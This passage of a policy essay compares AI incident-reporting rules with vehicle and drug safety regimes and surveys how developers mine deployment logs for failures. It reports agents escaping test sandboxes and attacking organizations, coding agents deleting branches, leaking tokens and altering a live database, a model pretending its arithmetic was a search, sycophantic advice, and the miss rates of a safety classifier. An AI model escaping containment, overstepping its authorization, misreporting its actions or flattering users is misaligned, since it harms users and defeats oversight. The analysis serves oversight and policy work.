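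Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, thinks the Act clearly does not cover testing. A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Both views appear in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. The official's reading would cover the Hugging Face incident, because the company has European customers, but not the earlier episodes inside OpenAI. Under that reading, a regulator would receive reports only after containment had failed badly enough to affect outsiders.

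OpenAI also filed a serious incident report about the German wiki. Hennis doubts that it had to, since nobody died, infrastructure kept working and messages on a little-used site are hardly serious property damage. OpenAI did not file a formal report on the RubyGems security incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). The AI Office knew of that incident and was in contact with the company. OpenAI may have had good reasons for treating the two incidents differently, but anyone who counted only formal reports would miss RubyGems.

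| Incident | EU Article 55 | State definition | A rule covering any damage to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on the German wiki | Reported, perhaps voluntarily | Probably not | Probably |
| Earlier Artifactory episodes | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Hugging Face breach | Disputed | Arguably not | Yes |
| Claude's attacks on three organizations | Disputed | Arguably not | Probably |

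Article 73 would not have helped even if it had been in effect, because it covers high-risk systems already on the market. Even a rule modeled on the Order would have missed the Artifactory episodes. A law would have to cover near misses to capture them, and NHTSA has declined to require near-miss reports for cars.

### The European Commission's inquiries

The Commission was discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic by August 1, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). On August 2, it gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. On September 7, it confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). It has not said when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the "undue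 delay" standard.

Both companies had also given the AI Office documents voluntarily. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Stanciuc, the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organizations in the EU.

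Formal investigations could open in December or January. In early December the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, and it has not concluded that either company broke the law. As in NHTSA's investigations, the first disclosures led the regulator to ask for more information. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission's independent scientific advisers have warned that many incidents may go unreported.

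### Proposals from other industries

**Drug safety.** US drug companies must report a side effect within 15 days if it is both serious and unexpected, and they report most others periodically. Arnold and Llerena propose a similar system for AI, in which developers would report events that are surprising, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or expose a safety or security failure, even if nobody was harmed. Developers would have to report the worst events promptly but could include most of the rest in periodic reports.

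They also want regulators to be able to stop requiring reports of a type of event once they understand it well. This would save work, but it could end the reports just when a regulator needs to know whether a fix has worked. NHTSA learned from later incidents that Tesla's Autopilot recall and Waymo's school-bus recall had not ended the failures they were meant to fix.

**Vehicle safety.** NHTSA can follow up a brief crash report with a long list of questions, and Arnold and Llerena want AI regulators to have similar investigative powers. Their questions about Hugging Face include how secure the sandbox was, how OpenAI detected the breach, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. A truthful answer to the last question would have revealed the two Artifactory episodes without a separate report on each.

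American pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses to NASA, which removes their names from the reports and has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within 10 days. A similar system for AI could let engineers report failed containment or suspicious test results to a body with no enforcement power. California already protects whistleblowers at AI companies and lets members of the public report incidents, but its reporting channel is designed for critical safety incidents rather than near misses.

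The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in 2025. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, cover matters such as the harm, the people affected and the AI system. If regulators used the same fields, they could more easily recognize the same failure in different countries. The Commission intends its Article 73 guidance to fit with the OECD's work on incidents, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

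The OECD's definitions may be more useful than its form. Its definition of an AI incident covers harm from developing AI as well as from using it, which would avoid the EU's dispute about testing. It also defines an *AI hazard* as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which would cover the Artifactory episodes. But the framework does not require anyone to report, so a government would have to write these definitions into law.

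### Objections

**Burden.** Companies may have to report one event under several laws, and A&O Shearman's summary of the EU guidance mentions the risk of "reporting fatigue". Regulators could reduce this burden by accepting a single report for several purposes. New York's law, for example, lets the state approve federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk. NHTSA assumes that each crash report takes two hours. At that rate, the 720 reports in the example above would take 1,440 hours, less than one person's working year. But finding the reportable events can take much longer than writing them up, as carmakers told NHTSA. If agents break minor rules millions of times a year, developers could report totals by type and describe only a sample in detail.

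**Security.** A report on an escaped agent may describe a flaw that others could exploit, and a public database of such reports would help attackers. This is a good reason to delay publication until the affected companies have fixed the flaw, but a weak reason to withhold the details from regulators. Secrecy can also leave other potential victims exposed. Arnold and Llerena therefore want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies and to share reports with allies under confidentiality agreements. California's exemption protects whole reports indefinitely, which goes much further than the redactions NHTSA allows.

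**Unclear definitions.** *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) says a key problem with the EU rules is that the threshold for a serious incident is hard to apply uniformly. "Loss of control" and "deception" are even harder to define, partly because they may depend on what a model was trying to do. Arnold and Llerena reply that either should be enough to trigger a report, but that a report should not require them. A legislature could add triggers that are easier to observe, such as an agent using a network, account or password that its operator had not authorized. Like the Order's 30-second rule, such a trigger would capture some harmless events, but a company could apply it before understanding the cause.

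**Chilled disclosure.** A developer that expects punishment for what it finds may test less or keep worse records. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that disclose voluntarily already attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. To reduce this risk, the EU's code states that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing", although this does not prevent the Commission from investigating what the report describes.

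Arnold and Llerena also suggest setting minimum testing requirements, so that a company cannot avoid reports by not looking for problems, and letting companies anonymize and combine their reports. Minimum requirements would probably help. Anonymous, combined reports are a poor way to find recurring failures, because a regulator could not tell whether five incidents involved the same model or ask the developer questions. NASA's method of collecting names and then removing them would avoid part of this problem if the regulator kept a code for each model and version.

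## How AI developers search deployment logs for recurring failures

The AI reporting laws leave out most minor failures, but developers' logs often record them. A chatbot log contains what the user typed and how the model answered. An AI agent's log can also include the commands the agent ran.

Deployment logs let a developer see near misses, such as when a user stops an agent from deleting a shared database. The developer also knows exactly which version of the model was running. Because the logs include ordinary use, the developer can calculate a failure rate by dividing the number of failures by the number of conversations, whereas NHTSA usually has to ask a company for its mileage before it can calculate a crash rate.

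Deployment logs contain less information about consequences than crash reports, which are filed after something has gone wrong in the world. A chat log ends when the user stops typing, so if someone acts on bad advice the next day, the developer may never find out.

### From logs to failure classes

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so developers have language models do most of the reading. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which Anthropic's Claude sorted a million conversations without staff having to read them. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights and explains its weaknesses in *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

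A search for recurring failures with such a tool usually goes like this:

1. The developer takes a random sample of logs, or only those that an automatic filter has flagged.
2. A language model answers fixed questions about each log, such as whether the assistant pushed back on the user.
3. Software converts the answers into numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones, often by k-means clustering.
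4. The model names and describes each group.
5. People check whether the descriptions fit.
6. The developer estimates how often the failure happens.
7. It changes the system and tests the new version on similar cases.

In Anthropic's original check, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their cluster. That check covered only descriptions of a conversation's topic and not judgments of how Claude had behaved, which matter more for finding failures. Other records can provide a more independent check. Anthropic compared the model's labels with telemetry from Claude Code, its coding agent, and found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code.

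Cluster size is a poor measure of how often a problem occurs, because two clustering runs on the same conversations produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends using clusters to understand a problem and a classifier with fixed categories to count its occurrences.

A count of failures in flagged logs needs a further correction, because the filter misses some failures. Suppose a filter flags 10,000 of 10 million conversations, and the developer finds 40 failures among them. The developer also checks a random sample of 100,000 unflagged conversations and finds two failures. Each of those two represents about 100 unflagged conversations, so the estimated total is 240 failures (40 + 2 × 99.9), most of which the filter missed. The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on two conversations, but counting only the flagged failures would have given a total of 40.

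### A test against experts' categories

Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, tested a similar method on recordings of robots and cars. Their method only sorts failures that have already been found, because it needs recordings with the moment of failure marked.

Software shortens each video by starting at the failure and working outward in both directions, keeping a frame only if it differs enough from the last one it kept. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then describes what happened and suggests a cause. OpenAI's o4-mini groups the suggested causes several times, with the instructions worded differently each time, and merges the results into one set of categories. It then assigns each failure to the categories that fit, or marks it as an outlier.

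The main test used RoboFail, a collection of failed robot tasks with eight failure modes defined by experts. It contains 100 simulated videos and 30 of a real robot arm. *Precision* measures how closely each category the method found matches the most similar expert category, averaged over all the categories it found. *Coverage* does the reverse, starting from the expert categories. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

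*combined score = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)*

| Method | Precision | Coverage | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTopic, an existing program for grouping texts | 0.785 | 0.625 | 0.696 |
| BERTopic with descriptions by a language model | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Gupta and colleagues, average single run | 0.818 | 0.900 | 0.849 |
| Gupta and colleagues, merged runs | 0.920 | 1.000 | 0.958 |

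The merging made the difference, since an average single run scored slightly below the better version of BERTopic. The method also assigned individual failures to categories with an F1 score of 85.5%, compared with 32.4% for a simpler method based on text similarity. (F1 combines the share of assignments that are correct with the share of true members found.)

These scores are less reliable than they look because the researchers used the same language model, o4-mini, to create the categories and to judge how closely they matched the expert ones. The scores also do not penalize a method for splitting one failure mode into several near-identical categories, since each would match the expert category closely. Such splitting would recreate the problem NHTSA had with GM's ignition switch, when evidence of one defect was scattered across many codes.

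The explanations of individual failures were less accurate than the categories. They matched the experts' explanations for 76% of the simulated failures and 57% of the real ones, again as judged by a language model. A category can be real even if some failures are wrongly assigned to it, so a developer could use this method to suggest categories before trusting it to count the failures in each.

#### The dashcam videos

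Gupta and colleagues also applied the method to 1,500 dashcam videos. They used videos from cars with human drivers because they knew of no public failure logs from automated vehicles. The resulting categories included rear-end collisions, right-of-way violations at intersections and unsafe lane changes, and closely resembled a US government list of crash scenarios. The videos had no expert labels, so the researchers could not score the categories as they had for RoboFail.

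It is also unclear which videos they grouped. They describe all 1,500 as collisions or near misses, but Moura, Zhu and Zvitia (2025), who assembled the collection, report 750 clips of normal driving, 400 collisions and 350 near-collisions in *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge*. Moura and colleagues also excluded events involving stationary objects, yet one of the categories is "Static Obstacles", which might consist of parked cars. But if the method also processed the normal clips, it may have assigned causes to failures that never happened.

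Even accurate categories of this kind would describe the circumstances of a crash, as most studies of the Order's public files do. Finding the mechanism behind it would require sensor and software logs, and the researchers had no such logs from automated cars to test.

The best evidence for the method comes from a simulated robot that kept colliding with things in an office. The method's categories included thin protruding objects and featureless walls. The researchers collected 40,000 more training samples, mostly from places with these features, and the robot's failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. Collecting the same number of samples evenly reduced it only to 34%. The categories evidently helped reduce the failures, which matters more than whether they match an expert's list.

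### Flattery in relationship advice

Language-model developers have published several failures they found in real use. One is *sycophancy*, in which a model agrees with or praises the user too readily. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000, and a classifier identified roughly 38,000 in which people wanted advice about their own lives.

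A second classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these. The rate was higher for spirituality (38%) than for relationships (25%), but relationships produced the most cases because they were a much more common topic, at 12% of the total. That works out to about 1,100 relationship cases (38,000 × 0.12 × 0.25).

Pushback from users may partly explain the sycophancy. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others, and users pushed back most often about relationships. Anthropic used these patterns to create artificial conversations for training. It then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6.

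Anthropic does not claim that the new training caused the improvement, because many other things changed between the two models. The classifiers were themselves Claude models, and staff checked only a small subset of their judgments by hand.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model might weaken people's control over their own lives, for example by validating a belief that others were persecuting them. They found severe potential for this in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential, so a developer that relied on ratings could have mistaken these conversations for successful ones.

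### Destructive coding agents

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log that Anthropic keeps of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. Agents deleted remote branches of code after misinterpreting an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributed all of these to one pattern, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user intended.

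Claude Code normally asks users for approval before it runs a command. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic suspected that many had stopped reading them. Anthropic therefore introduced *auto mode*, in which a classifier reviews potentially risky actions and blocks those the user does not seem to have authorized.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and on 52 dangerous ones that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged. The classifier mistakenly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the dangerous ones. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The test also leaves out any dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

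Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) analyzes customers' sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety software had flagged. A model scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several subscription types. It had also improved the classifier, which now checks whether a command would discard unsaved changes to code.

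Like the proportional reporting ratio, these percentages are shares of reports, not rates. If the software flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm would fall even if agents did just as much damage. A rate per 100,000 sessions, flagged or not, would be more informative, and a developer could calculate it from its logs.

Anthropic's controlled experiment is better evidence for the change. Anthropic inserted a dangerous command into one approval request for each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%.

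### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tried to find failures before release by replaying old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a model to grade replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior.

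One was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as though it had run a search. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later found that automatically auditing replayed conversations would have revealed it before that model's release.

They were much less successful at predicting how common the failure would be. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. The rate for GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so they expected a large fall, and the failure instead became about three times as common. They suspect that the replay software differed too much from the live system, and have since changed it. The increase shows that a developer can identify a class of failure without eliminating it.

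The method was better at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases across three releases, the rate of a category of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts did so in seven. But for GPT-5.4, replay's forecasts across all 20 categories were no better overall than assuming no change.

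### Rare failures and privacy

Williams and colleagues also calculated how rare a new failure could be before they might miss it. They assumed they would notice any failure that appeared at least 10 times in their audit of about 700,000 conversations. A failure that occurs once in 35,000 conversations would appear about 20 times on average and would almost certainly reach 10. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 7% chance of appearing at all, but a service with 10 million conversations a day would produce it about once a day.

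Clustering can also hide failures that are in the sample. Anthropic's tool drops or merges clusters that contain too few conversations or users. It also puts each conversation in only one cluster, although about 10% cover several topics. If an agent wrongly deleted data in 10 sessions out of 250,000, those sessions could easily go unnoticed in a large cluster about database maintenance. A developer can reduce this risk by filtering for suspected failures first and clustering only those.

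Anthropic sets these minimums to protect privacy. It gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the clusters it planned to publish. They could not identify any, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project through distinctive phrases in its description. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially for future studies, which will make rare failures even harder to see in the results.

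Descriptions that quote the original conversation are especially likely to leak identifying details, according to *CanaryBench* (2026), which measures such leaks by planting unique strings in artificial conversations. But quotations are also one of the easiest ways to check a model's judgment. Jang could require quotations from crash narratives because NHTSA had already published the text.

Privacy controls can also delay the investigation of known problems. In 2025, three bugs made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2025), said its evaluations had missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. In April 2026, Claude Code users complained repeatedly of poor performance before Anthropic announced that it had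 traced the problems to three changes (Fortune, 2026). These cases suggest that even developers with millions of logs need a good way to handle complaints.

These studies omit some of the most important logs. OpenAI's main analysis excluded business accounts, software that connects directly to its models, and conversations with attached files. Anthropic also excluded business customers from the data it analyzed for outside researchers. Business customers probably give agents some of the widest access to valuable systems, so failures of those agents could do the most damage.

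### Misleading clusters

A model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however trivial. Anthropic warns that the resulting clusters overstate how often and how seriously things go wrong, and recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". Its own instructions to Claude slightly favor clusters that clearly describe harm. This helps reveal real problems, but it may also lead Claude to describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic withheld the answers to one of the Oxford researchers' questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading clusters.

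Another risk is that a developer's model may miss the same failures as the similar model whose conversations it grades. If Claude did not identify advice as harmful when giving it, another copy may not identify it as harmful when reading the log. Where privacy rules allow, developers could reasonably check for this by grading a random sample with another company's model and having people review the conversations where the two models' grades differ.

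### What developers choose to publish

The incident laws would require developers to report few of the failures described here, so the public mostly learns about the ones companies choose to disclose. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo reports that researchers complain that AI companies release only the data they want people to see. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," says Anka Reuel of Stanford, who co-leads a project that collects and analyzes real AI conversations.

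In 2026, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) choose their own questions for its tool. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review their work for privacy problems, confidential information, inaccuracies and details that might help people misuse Claude, but it could not veto unflattering findings. It redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed for each group and published the rest.

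This is a clear improvement on a company choosing both the questions and the answers, but Anthropic still selected the groups and ran the tool. The researchers never saw the conversations, so they could not check whether a cluster's description was accurate.

Outsiders can also replay public conversations, as Williams and colleagues did with 100,000 from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates of how often OpenAI's models misbehaved were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. This method is accurate enough for a rough check on the rates a chatbot developer publishes, but it would be much less useful for coding agents, whose failures often depend on files and systems that a chat transcript does not include.
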